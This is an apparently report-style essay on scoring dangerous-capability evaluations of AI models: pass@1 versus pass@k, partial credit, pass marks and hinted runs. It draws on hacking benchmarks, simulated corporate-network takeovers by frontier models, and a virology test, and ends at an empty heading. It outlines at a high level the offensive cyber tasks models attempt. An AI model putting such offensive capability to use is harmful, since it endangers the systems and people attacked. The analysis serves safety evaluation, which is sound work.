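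Counting repeated attempts is hardest to defend when a test measures laboratory advice. If each failed procedure takes three weeks, 30 attempts in a row take 90 weeks. A failure is also difficult to interpret, since the cause could be bad advice, poor materials or poor technique. In a trial that Anthropic ran with Opus 4.5, people using the model scored substantially higher than people using earlier models and made fewer critical errors, but their remaining errors still made their protocols unworkable. Pass@1 is closer to a lone novice's situation. A state programme could run several attempts at once and has experts to catch mistakes before anyone enters the laboratory, so pass@*k* with a small *k* is more realistic there. Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns help to such state programmes.

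In AI research there is usually no target to alert, and a large developer can pay for many attempts, though they can be expensive. OpenAI gives a model 24 hours for each competition in MLE-bench, a test of building machine-learning systems, so 30 attempts at one competition would take 720 hours of machine time. A developer can easily check whether a program runs faster, but it is hard to tell whether a research idea is good. Anthropic found that even with a measurable goal, Opus 4.6 sometimes kept changing solutions that already worked and introduced bugs into its final submissions.

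The best of 30 runs is a sensible measure of whether a model can produce a valuable speedup, but a poor measure of whether it can replace a researcher. Anthropic's threshold is full automation of an entry-level researcher's job, which the company says requires robust competence over long periods. If someone still has to pick out the one good result in 30, the job isn't fully automated, because picking out good results is part of it.

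### Which rule supports which claim

For any given set of runs, pass@k is never below pass@1, and pass@1 is never below the all-k score. A model that falls below a threshold on pass@30 would therefore also fall below it on the other two. Pass@k is the safest score to use for ruling out a dangerous capability, and the all-k score is the safest for claiming that a model can do something reliably.

| Claim | Suitable rule |
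|---|---|
| The model cannot do this | pass@k, with *k* at least as large as a determined attacker could afford |
| An attacker with a given budget could do this | pass@k, with *k* set by the budget |
| The model would succeed against a certain share of targets, with one try at each | pass@1 |
| The model can do this reliably without supervision | all-k |

In Irregular's tests of GPT-5.4 on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking scenarios, the model solved 5 of 11 challenges, but its average success rate across all 11 was 11%. On the five it solved, it succeeded about one time in four. The five solved challenges make it hard to rule out this kind of hacking, though the low average is evidence against the claim that the model could run such operations dependably.

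A high pass@k score can keep evaluators from ruling out a dangerous capability without proving that the model has it. OpenAI reasoned this way about GPT-5.4. It treated the model as having High hacking capability because the model had met each of OpenAI's early-warning thresholds, but said it could not be certain the model had the capability. Anthropic says that consistent success on tasks involving attacks on remote servers is probably the minimum for a model to give meaningful help, partly because real systems resist repeated intrusion. Opus 4.6 solved five of seven such tasks under a pass@30 rule. That score is too high to comfortably rule out a dangerous capability, but it does not show whether the model succeeds consistently.

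OpenAI departed from the safer rule when it ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.4. One of the three tests behind that conclusion was its set of 20 internal research problems, scored by pass@1. A low pass@k would have been stronger evidence, though pass@1 is defensible because an engineer might struggle to pick the right diagnosis out of a dozen. OpenAI may already have the data to calculate pass@k. The best score on the test was 8.33%, which is impossible with one attempt at each of 20 problems, because each problem would be worth five percentage points. Five successes in 60 attempts would produce that score.

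Even a pass@30 of zero does not show that a model cannot solve a task. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail 30 times in a row about 74% of the time, but an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators who rule out a capability based on repeated attempts should therefore state how many attempts the rule-out covers.

### When a high score helps the developer

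High scores on dangerous-capability tests can lead to restrictions on a model, so developers sometimes have reason to want low ones. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability, the highest level in its framework, for the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then said that it would limit access to the model's most advanced hacking capabilities, starting with a group of testers. A developer that wanted to avoid such restrictions would prefer a strict scoring rule.

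The same ability is also a selling point. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model state of the art in cybersecurity and other fields, and advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. A lenient scoring rule is more useful for marketing, so a developer could report pass@k there and pass@1 in its safety assessment without misstating either score.

Readers therefore cannot tell which way a developer was leaning from the scoring rule alone. They also need to know what the developer concluded. If the developer concluded that its model lacks a dangerous capability, that conclusion deserves more trust when it is based on pass@30 than on pass@1, because the developer chose a rule that made it harder to reach. When a developer is promoting what its model can do, pass@1 is the stricter rule, and a claim based on it deserves more trust.

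## Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

Pass@1 and pass@k both count successes, so evaluators must first decide what counts as one. On the invented grid, crediting each completed step instead of each captured flag raised the average from 35% to 55% for the same twenty attempts. The gap can be much wider on long tasks, where a model may complete nearly every step and still not reach the goal.

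### Four rules for scoring an attempt

A tester can score a single attempt in four ways:

1. All-or-nothing: the attempt earns 1 if the model reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.
2. Share of steps: the tester divides the task into *M* steps, and an attempt that completes *m* of them earns *m*/*M*.
3. Weighted rubric: a rubric is a list of criteria for grading a piece of work. The grader, who may be a person or another model, gives criterion *j* a mark *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1. The attempt earns Σ*w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ, where the weights *w*ⱼ add up to 1.
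4. Pass mark: the tester calculates a continuous score, such as a rubric score or a speedup, and gives the attempt 1 if it reaches a chosen cutoff and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a model has to find a flaw in a company's network, log in, reach the database server and copy the data. It does everything except copy the data.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 |
| Share of steps | 75% |
| Rubric that gives half the weight to copying the data | 50% |
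| Pass mark of 70% on the share of steps | 1 |
| Pass mark of 70% on that rubric | 0 |

A pass mark and all-or-nothing scoring look the same in a table of results, because both produce a percentage of tasks passed. But with a pass mark of 70%, an attack may pass without stealing anything.

Hacking tests use several variants of these rules, as the appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows. CVE-Bench gives full credit for any one of eight outcomes, such as reading protected files or gaining extra privileges. ExploitBench ranks 16 capabilities and gives credit for each. The highest is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the target, and a model that achieves it earns all 16 points. ExploitGym gives credit only for arbitrary code execution. For SCONE-Bench, a test of attacks on blockchain contracts, Anthropic's main measure is the simulated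 money stolen, so one contract that holds a lot of money can count for more than many small ones. Epoch AI instead measures the share of contracts exploited.

### What an average of steps assumes

Averaging steps treats them as equally valuable. In the Cybench task MOTP, the flag earns one of five points, and the other four are for naming two files, an operator and a type of value. GPT-4o missed only the question asking which file contained the login bypass. The file's name appeared in the next question, and GPT-4o still recovered the flag. If the benchmark's designers had split the search for the file into three questions, the same run would have earned a lower score.

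An average also hides differences in difficulty. A model that can do every step of a 32-step attack except the last scores 97%. If the step it can't do comes first and the others depend on it, the same model scores 0%.

Even when all steps are equally hard, their order matters. Suppose a model has probability *q* of completing each of *M* steps. If it must complete them in order and stops at its first failure, it finishes the task with probability *q*ᴹ and completes *q* + *q*² + … + *q*ᴹ steps on average. If it can try every step regardless of the others, its average share of steps is simply *q*. For a 32-step task:

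| Chance of success per step | Average share, any order | Average share, fixed order | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 27% | 3% |
| 95% | 95% | 48% | 19% |
| 98% | 98% | 73% | 52% |
| 99% | 99% | 85% | 72% |

A reader can infer very little about how often the model finished from the average share of steps completed alone. If a task has *M* steps and the average share is μ, the share of attempts that finished is at most μ and at least 1 − *M*(1 − μ), or zero if that is negative. With 32 steps, the lower limit is zero unless the model completes more than 31 steps on average.

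### A reversal on Cybench

Cybench is an early example of partial credit changing a ranking. In the 2024 paper, OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest on the subtasks, which are intermediate questions, with 46.8% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 43.9%. But when the models worked without the subtasks to guide them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks and o1-preview solved 10.0%.

That comparison changes both the scoring rule and the type of run. Zhang and colleagues score subtasks only in guided runs, where the model receives the questions one by one, so the 46.8% and the 10.0% come from different runs. A cleaner comparison would use only the guided runs and compare the subtask score with how often the model recovered the flag.

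| Model | Subtasks, guided runs | Flags, guided runs | Flags, unguided runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 46.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.9% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% |

In the guided runs, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o rank in the opposite order when scored by flags instead of subtasks. Llama 3.1 405B recovered as many flags as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but earned less than half the partial credit. Luck may account for some of the gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o, since it is only three flags and each model had one attempt per task. Guidance cannot explain the reversal, because both rankings come from the same runs.

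Changing the agent software had a similar effect. Counting the best of three guided attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 17.5% of the flags with the standard agent and 27.5% with one that could type into a live terminal session. Its subtask score fell slightly, from 51.1% to 49.1%, so a tester who looked only at partial credit would have missed the four additional solved tasks.

### "The Last Ones"

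UK AISI built a much longer test called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the model starts without any login details and must cross four subnetworks and about 20 machines to reach a protected database.

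AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps with no completed attacks. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

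The May post shows average steps only as curves on a chart, but the number of completed attacks limits what those averages could be. The newer checkpoint's six successes contributed 192 steps, and its four failures contributed at most 31 each, so its average was between 19.2 and 31.6 steps. The same calculation gives a range of 9.6 to 31.3 for GPT-5.5.

| Rule | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, April | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
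|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of steps | 50% | 69% | 60% to 99% | 30% to 98% |
| Attacks completed | 0% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| At least one success in ten | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ten successes in ten | No | No | No | No |

The April version of Mythos Preview took over an entire corporate network three times in ten and completed 69% of the attack on average. A headline could accurately report the takeover, the average, or the 70% failure rate. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, but reporting only that it completed 38% more steps than Opus 4.6 would make the improvement look like steady progress.

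Combining the two measures shows that much of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the attempts it finished. Its three successes account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in ten attempts, so its seven failures averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average of 16.

The averages also suggest that some steps are harder than others. If all steps were equally hard and had to be completed in order, a model averaging 16 steps, as Opus 4.6 did, would finish about two attempts in ten, and one averaging 22, as Mythos Preview did, would finish between four and five. Opus 4.6 finished none and Mythos Preview finished three. A few difficult steps late in the attack would produce this pattern, but ten attempts are too few to confirm that explanation.

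Completion rates are imprecise with so few attempts. The Decoder earlier reported that GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts, so AISI's May figure of 3 of 10 raised its completion rate by ten percentage points. Mythos Preview's increase from 3 to 6 completions is also weak evidence of improvement on its own. If two equally capable models made 10 attempts each and completed 9 in total, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time. Average steps could help because they also include information from failed attempts.

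*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) scored the newer checkpoint by the share of the 32 steps it completed over five attempts. The model received feedback on whether it had completed the whole attack but not on partial progress, so partial credit affected only its score. Feedback on each successful step would also help the model.

Publishing only one measure can make a result hard to use. AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", involves an attack on an industrial control system. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had done so. Epoch AI left this result out of its index of hacking ability because the index uses the average number of steps completed on AISI's networks, which AISI had not published for this result.

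### Virology questions with several right answers

All-or-nothing scoring matters even for a single question. The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses, uses multiple-response questions, in which more than one of the listed statements may be true. A model earns credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

Suppose a question has six statements, and a model knows whether each of four is true but has to guess on the other two. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it gets credit only if both guesses are right. If the tester gave credit for each statement separately, the model would score five out of six on average. The tester could also rewrite the question so that only one statement is true and the model has to pick it. If the true statement is one of the two the model is unsure about, it has an even chance of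 picking correctly.

| Scoring rule | Model unsure about two statements | Pure guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement must be right | 25% | 1.6% |
| One right answer out of six | 50% | 17% |
| Credit for each statement | 83% | 50% |

The same knowledge produces scores from 25% to 83%, depending on the scoring rule. A score of 60% is barely better than guessing when each correct answer earns credit, but impressive when the model must judge every statement in a question correctly. On six-statement questions, a model would have to judge about 92% of statements correctly to score 60% under the strict rule, assuming its errors were independent.

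Any comparison with human experts therefore has to use the same scoring rule and the same questions for both. Some of the test's questions include images, and a text-only subset leaves these out. The subset doesn't test the ability to interpret what a researcher sees in the laboratory, and it may be easier or harder than the full test. A model's score on the subset should be compared with the experts' score on that subset, not on the full test.

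The strict rule suits laboratory advice reasonably well because one wrong instruction can ruin an experiment. However, an expert might spot the wrong instruction and benefit from the rest. For such a user, a strict score understates how much the model could help.

### Rubrics and finished work

AI research rarely has anything like a flag to check, so testers often use rubrics. PaperBench, which tests whether a model can replicate published AI research, uses hierarchical rubrics checked by authors, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *EverydayBench*. A hierarchical rubric breaks a large goal into smaller ones until each is specific enough to grade, then combines the marks level by level into an overall score.

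If a rubric gives 40% of the weight to writing the code, 30% to running the experiments and 30% to matching the published results, a model that writes perfect code but never runs it scores 40%. If the weights were 20%, 20% and 60%, the same work would score 20%. Either set of weights can be appropriate, but a developer asking whether a model could replace a researcher should give the results more weight than one asking whether it could help with programming.

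Full replication is much harder than earning a respectable rubric score. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), an accounting benchmark from the company Mercor, shows how large such a gap can be, although it does not test a dangerous capability. It evaluated nine models on 160 tasks with an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria each.

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks fully correct (pass@1) |
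|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 40.8% | 4.1% |

The best model met more than half the criteria but completed fewer than one task in ten without a mistake. Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol rank in opposite orders on these two measures, though their difference in criteria met is not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.8 met significantly more of the criteria than Grok 4.5, but the two models completed the same share of tasks without a mistake.

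No simple formula converts between partial-credit and all-or-nothing scores. If a model had an independent 56% chance of meeting each criterion, it would get a ten-criterion task fully right about 0.3% of the time. Claude Fable 5 got tasks fully right much more often than that because tasks vary in difficulty and criteria within a task tend to be met or missed together.

Grading errors distort all-or-nothing scores more than partial-credit scores. Benchek and colleagues compared an AI grader's decisions with those of human experts. The grader accepted 97.4% of the criteria that the experts considered met. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would wrongly reject at least one criterion in about 30% of flawless answers to a 14-criterion task. The average number of criteria met would hardly change, because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Of the 1,687 criteria compared,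 the grader wrongly rejected 21 and wrongly accepted 28.

### Moving the pass mark

A pass mark turns rubric scores into a count of successes, and where it is set can affect that count more than which model is tested. EverydayBench has 77 tasks from everyday life and work, such as planning a trip or comparing products. A grader scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, and the benchmark uses the weighted average as the overall score. To pass, a result needs an overall score of at least 85% and at least 3 on every part.

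Huang and colleagues recalculated the pass rate with different marks, using 1,463 runs from 19 combinations of model, agent software and reasoning effort.

| Pass mark | All runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.86% | 85.71% | 81.82% |
| 80% | 44.09% | 75.32% | 74.03% |
| 85% | 31.72% | 54.55% | 54.55% |
| 90% | 18.39% | 33.77% | 33.77% |
| 95% | 7.38% | 11.69% | 15.58% |

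Raising the pass mark from 75% to 95% cuts the overall pass rate by a factor of seven. It also changes which of the top two models is ahead. Opus 5.5 leads by three tasks at 75%, they tie at 85%, and Fable 5.1 leads by three tasks at 95%.

The pass rate falls so steeply because many results have only small flaws. Among four of the highest-scoring combinations, 72% of the marks below 5 were 4s. A single point from the grader can therefore decide whether a result passes. On a task with four equally weighted parts, marks of 5, 4, 4 and 4 average exactly 85% and pass, while four 4s average 80% and fail.

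The requirement of at least 3 on every part had much less effect, and removing it would have allowed only five more runs to pass. It is still a useful safeguard because an average can hide a serious failure in one part. The bottom of the scale also affects scores, since a result that earns the lowest mark on every part still gets 20%, while one in the wrong format gets zero.

Answers in the wrong format may help explain why GPT-6 Sol with the Qwen Code agent ranked seventeenth by average score but eighth by pass rate, since a few zeros can lower an average without affecting the results that pass. The pass-rate rankings were fairly stable when the pass mark changed. For pass marks from 75% to 90%, their correlation with the ranking at 85% was at least 0.94.

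That stability is less reassuring for dangerous-capability tests, because developers compare the scores with fixed thresholds. If a developer had decided in advance that a pass rate below 50% would rule out a capability, Opus 5.5 would have been above the threshold with a pass mark of 85% and below it with a pass mark of 90%. Likewise, Opus 4.6's speedup of 190× exceeds a mark of 100× but not one of 200×.

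### Whether unfinished work is evidence of danger

The main argument for partial credit is that it can give early warning. All-or-nothing scoring gives 0% both to a model that fails at the second step of an attack and to one that fails at the last. In the 32-step example, a model with a 90% chance of success per step would fail all ten of its attempts about 70% of the time, although it would complete almost nine steps per attempt on average. In AISI's April results, Opus 4.6 got halfway through "The Last Ones" on average but never finished it. Mythos Preview, released two months after Opus 4.6, did finish, so a developer that had tracked only completed attacks would have had little warning.

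The argument against partial credit is that the harm may depend on the last step. An exploit that crashes a program may not let the attacker control it, and a mostly complete protocol may produce nothing. In such cases, a high step score can make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI's simulated networks add to this problem because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model can earn credit for noisy early steps that would have ended a real attack.

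An incomplete attack can still do harm. An intruder who steals passwords partway through an attack has already done damage, and can sell them or return later. A skilled attacker may also take over at the step where the model gets stuck. All-or-nothing scores are better evidence of what a model can do alone, while step scores are better evidence of how much it could help someone who can complete the steps it can't.

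When testers want to rule out a dangerous capability, a low average share of steps completed is usually stronger evidence than a lack of completed tasks, because it shows that the model was not close to finishing. The exception is a test in which an early obstacle blocks all later steps. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", but AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean it was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer network. To find out what it could do beyond that point, a tester would have to help it past the obstacle, which would make the rest of the attempt a guided run.

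## Guided and unguided runs

A tester can help a model past an obstacle with one sentence or with a page of working code. Published hacking tests use five degrees of help. The table gives an example of each for MOTP, the Cybench task with the leaked password and the faulty login check. Zhang and colleagues used only the first and third degrees, and the examples for the other three are invented.

| Degree of help | Example for MOTP | Who could supply it in real life |
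|---|---|---|
| Goal only | An instruction to capture the flag, with the starting files | Anyone |
| Description of the weakness | "The login page mishandles one-time codes" | Anyone, once the flaw is public |
| Intermediate questions in order | "Which file contains the account credentials?" | Someone who knows the solution |
| Rough plan | "Find the credentials, then get past the one-time code" | Someone who knows the solution, or a skilled attacker who guesses right |
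| Part of the solution | A script that does everything except the last step | Someone who has nearly solved the task |

The order is approximate, since a precise description of a flaw can be worth more than a vague plan.

Help in this sense gives information about one particular task, whereas a better terminal, a longer time limit or a prompt that tells the model to plan ahead can be the same for every task. Web search and telling a model to carry on are borderline cases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company built one cyber-range scenario around a 2025 flaw and originally intended models to have web access for it. With that access, a model given only the goal could look up a description of the flaw. When GPT-5.3-Codex stopped without solving one of Irregular's challenges, often because it had asked for hints or given up, Irregular resumed the session. Resuming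 reveals nothing about the solution, but the model can infer that it hasn't finished.

### Two modes and three scores on Cybench

An unguided Cybench run ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its 15 rounds. In a guided run, the model gets a series of questions, with up to five rounds and one chance to answer each. It moves on to the next question whether or not it succeeds, and the last question asks for the flag.

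Zhang and colleagues call the three resulting scores unguided performance, subtask-guided performance (whether the model finds the flag in a guided run) and subtask performance (the partial-credit score). The first two are comparable because both depend only on whether the model finds the flag, not on its earlier answers.

The 2024 results, with one attempt per task in each mode, show no consistent benefit from guidance:

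| Model | Unguided | Guided | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | +2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | +1 |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | +3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | −1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | +1 |

Together the eight models recovered 31 flags without guidance and 35 with it, out of 320 attempts in each mode. That difference could easily be luck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one fewer task with guidance, but that could easily be luck too, and the drop disappeared when the researchers took the best of three attempts. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, each with four versions of the agent software. Guidance raised the score in six of these eight combinations and left it unchanged in two. The biggest gain was GPT-4o's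 with a live terminal session, from 10% to 20%.

The two modes also differ in how long the model can work. A guided run allows five rounds per question, so MOTP, which has five questions, allows up to 25 rounds, compared with 15 in an unguided run. But if the attack itself takes eight rounds, the model may run out of rounds on the final question even though it knows exactly what to do. To separate the effect of the added information from the effect of the per-question limit, a tester would have to give both modes the same total number of rounds and let the model divide them as it liked.

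Guidance also seemed to let models solve harder tasks. The hardest task GPT-4o solved without guidance had a first solve time of 11 minutes, while the hardest it solved with guidance, MOTP, had an estimated first solve time of 52 minutes. Zhang and colleagues caution that these times are hard to compare because MOTP comes from a different competition, HKCert. They add that first solve times are a noisier guide to difficulty in guided runs because the human teams had no intermediate questions. The same caution applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best guided result, a task that took the fastest human team 2 hours 3 minutes. The model solved it with a live terminal, three attempts and a list of questions that led towards the answer.

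### How much help OpenAI's models needed

OpenAI has tested models with different amounts of help to find out how far they are from completing an attack alone. The *o3 and o4 mini system card*, from April 2025, introduced the company's cyber range with two scenarios, a network modelled on a small online retailer and a simpler exercise on two machines. OpenAI ran each scenario under three conditions. In the normal condition, the model got only the goal and a key for logging in to its starting machine. In the second, it also got a rough plan, and in the third, it got part of the code for the solution.

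No model solved either scenario unaided or with the plan. The plan did help o3 and o4-mini get noticeably further through the retailer scenario, because it showed which parts of the network were relevant and roughly what order to approach them in. With the partial code, they solved both scenarios with fairly high accuracy. OpenAI concluded that neither model posed a high risk of running attacks autonomously, since neither had solved a scenario without solution code.

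In its GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI expanded the range to five scenarios and dropped the partial-code condition because it had made the task too easy. The card for GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, describes 15 scenarios and names no condition with hints. This table counts a scenario as solved if the model succeeded at least once:

| Model | Alone | With a rough plan | With partial code |
|---|---|---|---|
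| o3 and o4-mini (each) | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Not run |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Not run |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 of 15 | Not reported | Not reported |

GPT-5-thinking-mini solved one of five scenarios on its own and four when given a rough plan. Anyone who saw "4 of 5" without knowing about the plan would have badly overestimated what the model could do by itself.

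OpenAI also scored runs with and without hints differently, which makes its charts easy to misread. The GPT-5 card reports pass@12 for runs without hints and pass@1 for runs with them, each from 30 attempts. GPT-5-thinking-mini solved the two-machine exercise without hints in 2 of 30 attempts, which is a pass@12 of 65% by Chen and colleagues' formula. If the model had also succeeded twice in 30 attempts with hints, its pass@1 would have been 7%, and hints would have appeared to make it much worse at the task. It would have needed about 20 successes with hints to match its score without them.

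The number of attempts also affects the result. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the model failed the two-machine exercise both alone and with hints. In August, OpenAI ran more attempts, and the same model solved it alone once in 30 attempts. OpenAI had run 16 attempts in July, and a model with a 1-in-30 success rate would fail all 16 about 58% of the time. A model that seems unable to solve a scenario without hints may therefore solve it rarely.

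The retailer scenario gives some reason to treat success with hints as an early warning. In April 2025, o3 and o4-mini needed partial code to solve it. In August, GPT-5-thinking-mini solved it when given a plan. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November, passed it without help, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card. A developer that tracked only the runs without help would have seen no success until GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. However, this is only one scenario, and a pass required only one success in 16 attempts.

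Dropping the easier conditions is reasonable once models succeed without help. For the three scenarios that GPT-5.3-Codex failed, hints could still show whether it lacked one fact or most of the necessary skill. OpenAI learned something similar about another scenario, which earlier models had solved only when given specific technical details and which GPT-5.3-Codex solved without them.

### Describing the flaw

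*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a milder form of help. It tests agents on 40 critical web application flaws in two settings. In the zero-day setting, named after flaws not yet disclosed, the agent gets a general instruction to attack the application. In the one-day setting, it also gets a description of the flaw from the US government's public vulnerability database.

The original study tested three kinds of agent software with GPT-4o, making five attempts at each task. Its results section gives a best success rate of 13% without the description and 25% with it, but its introduction gives 13% as the best rate with the description. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which tabulates published results on the benchmark, lists the study's rates as 8% and 10% without the description and 7% and 12.5% with it, presumably for one attempt and five. The description may have roughly doubled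 these older agents' success rate or made almost no difference, depending on which figures are right.

For one of the three agents, AutoGPT, the description lowered the score over five attempts. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that, without the description, it sometimes exploited an easier flaw than the one described. CVE-Bench gives credit for any of its eight kinds of damage, so these easier exploits counted. A hint can therefore lower the score if it directs the model to a hard solution when the grader would have accepted an easy one.

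For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used the harder zero-day prompt and also withheld source code, so the model had to probe the applications from outside. It still scored 90% on pass@1, and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. A run with descriptions would add little, since it could raise GPT-5.3-Codex's score by at most ten points.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) varies the help in finer steps and grades more narrowly. It uses 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The model must write an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. At level 0, the model gets only the program's code. Level 1, the standard setting, adds a short description of the flaw, typically about 24 words. Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashes, and level 3 adds the repair.

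GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% (141 of 1,507) at level 1, which adds a description of the flaw. Wang and colleagues report that levels 2 and 3 raised its success rate greatly. The description helped less on the 142 flaws disclosed after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, where the model reproduced five without it and eight with it.

The level 0 score is low partly because the model may look for any flaw but earns credit only for the one that the task's designers had in mind. Across their experiments, Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs that crashed a program even after its repair, and the grader counts such inputs as failures. Some of these inputs led to previously unreported flaws. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the current code of 431 projects and no descriptions, it found seven previously unknown flaws. A score of 3.5% would have been poor evidence that the model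 could not discover flaws unaided.

Level numbers have no meaning outside their own benchmark. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) has three levels modelled on CyberGym's, with different contents:

| Level | CyberGym | AgentCyberRange, network tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Program code | Address of the first machine |
| 1 | Adds a description of the flaw | Adds a map of the network |
| 2 | Adds the place where the program crashes | Adds specific known flaws and hints |
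| 3 | Adds the repair | No such level |

Readers of a CyberGym score also need to know which tasks it covers. A run of the full set cost about $3,000 per model, so Wang and colleagues also provide a random sample of 300 tasks. Their highest score, 22.0% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, comes from this sample. For a model scoring near 22%, the score on a random sample of 300 tasks should be within about four percentage points of the full-set score 95% of the time. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored 7.7% on the sample and 7.8% on the full set.

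Wang and colleagues also recommend ten tasks for smaller experiments, which *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses. The set deliberately includes both flaws that leading agents usually reproduce and flaws they rarely reproduce, so a score of 50% on it does not estimate the score on all 1,507 tasks.

### Helping a model and helping a person

A guided score measures what a model can do with good advice from a person. This is some evidence of how much the model could help a skilled attacker, since an expert who cannot write an exploit may still know where to look, and a model that succeeds once it has a plan could do the rest. But the score doesn't establish whether the person needed the model. Someone who already has most of the solution code, as o3 did in OpenAI's third condition, may be able to finish the job alone.

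Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts alone and 60% with the test author's hints. An attacker working with the model can supply an equally good hint with probability *h*, and any other hint is as useful as none. If the attacker does nothing else, the pair succeeds with probability

$$0.6h + 0.05(1-h)$$

The pair succeeds 55% of the time when *h* = 90% and 16% of the time when *h* = 20%. The guided score equals the pair's success rate only if the attacker's hints are always as good as the author's. Even then, the model's contribution is the difference between the pair's success rate and the attacker's own. If an expert would succeed 50% of the time alone and the pair succeeds 60% of the time, the model adds 10 percentage points.

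Test authors' hints are most open to criticism for the assumption about *h*. An author who knows the solution never sends the model the wrong way, while a real attacker can spend a day on a promising lead that turns out to be worthless. OpenAI gave the models a plan that showed which parts of the network mattered, and working that out is a large part of an intrusion. Cybench's questions help the model even more, because each one reveals that there is something to find, and a later question may reveal the answer to an earlier one.

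This objection does not apply to hints that are already public. CVE-Bench's descriptions come from a database that anyone can read, so an attacker who targets a known flaw will have them. The disagreement over CyberGym's higher levels is harder to settle. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* treats level 1 as the most realistic, on the grounds that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. Wang and colleagues defend level 3 as realistic because attackers routinely study published repairs to attack systems that have not yet installed them. Each view fits a different situation, since somebody investigating a bug report has no repair to study, but an attacker on the day after a security update does. Even level 1 is a little generous, because the researchers removed flaws whose original description was too vague.

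Scripted hints can also be worse than a real expert's, because an expert can watch a run, notice a mistake and suggest something else. OpenAI's plan stayed the same whatever the model did. Attackers can reuse good advice, too. If a thousand companies run the same software, one expert can write a plan once and give it to a thousand copies of the model. The guided score then describes most of those attacks better than the unguided score does.

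A direct test would compare skilled people working alone, similar people working with the model, and the model by itself. Without such a test, a guided score supports narrower claims. Failure despite an accurate plan and many attempts is better evidence that a model lacks the ability than failure without help, provided that the hints don't steer it away from an easier route. The o3 result was good evidence of this kind, since the model solved neither scenario even when given a plan. OpenAI's case for GPT-5-thinking-mini was weaker. The company argued that the model's results did not amount to significant cyber risk, partly because the model had needed considerable help with most of the scenarios it solved. That is relevant to whether the model could attack a network by itself, but it offers little reassurance about what someone able to provide that help could do with the model.

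### What a card has to state

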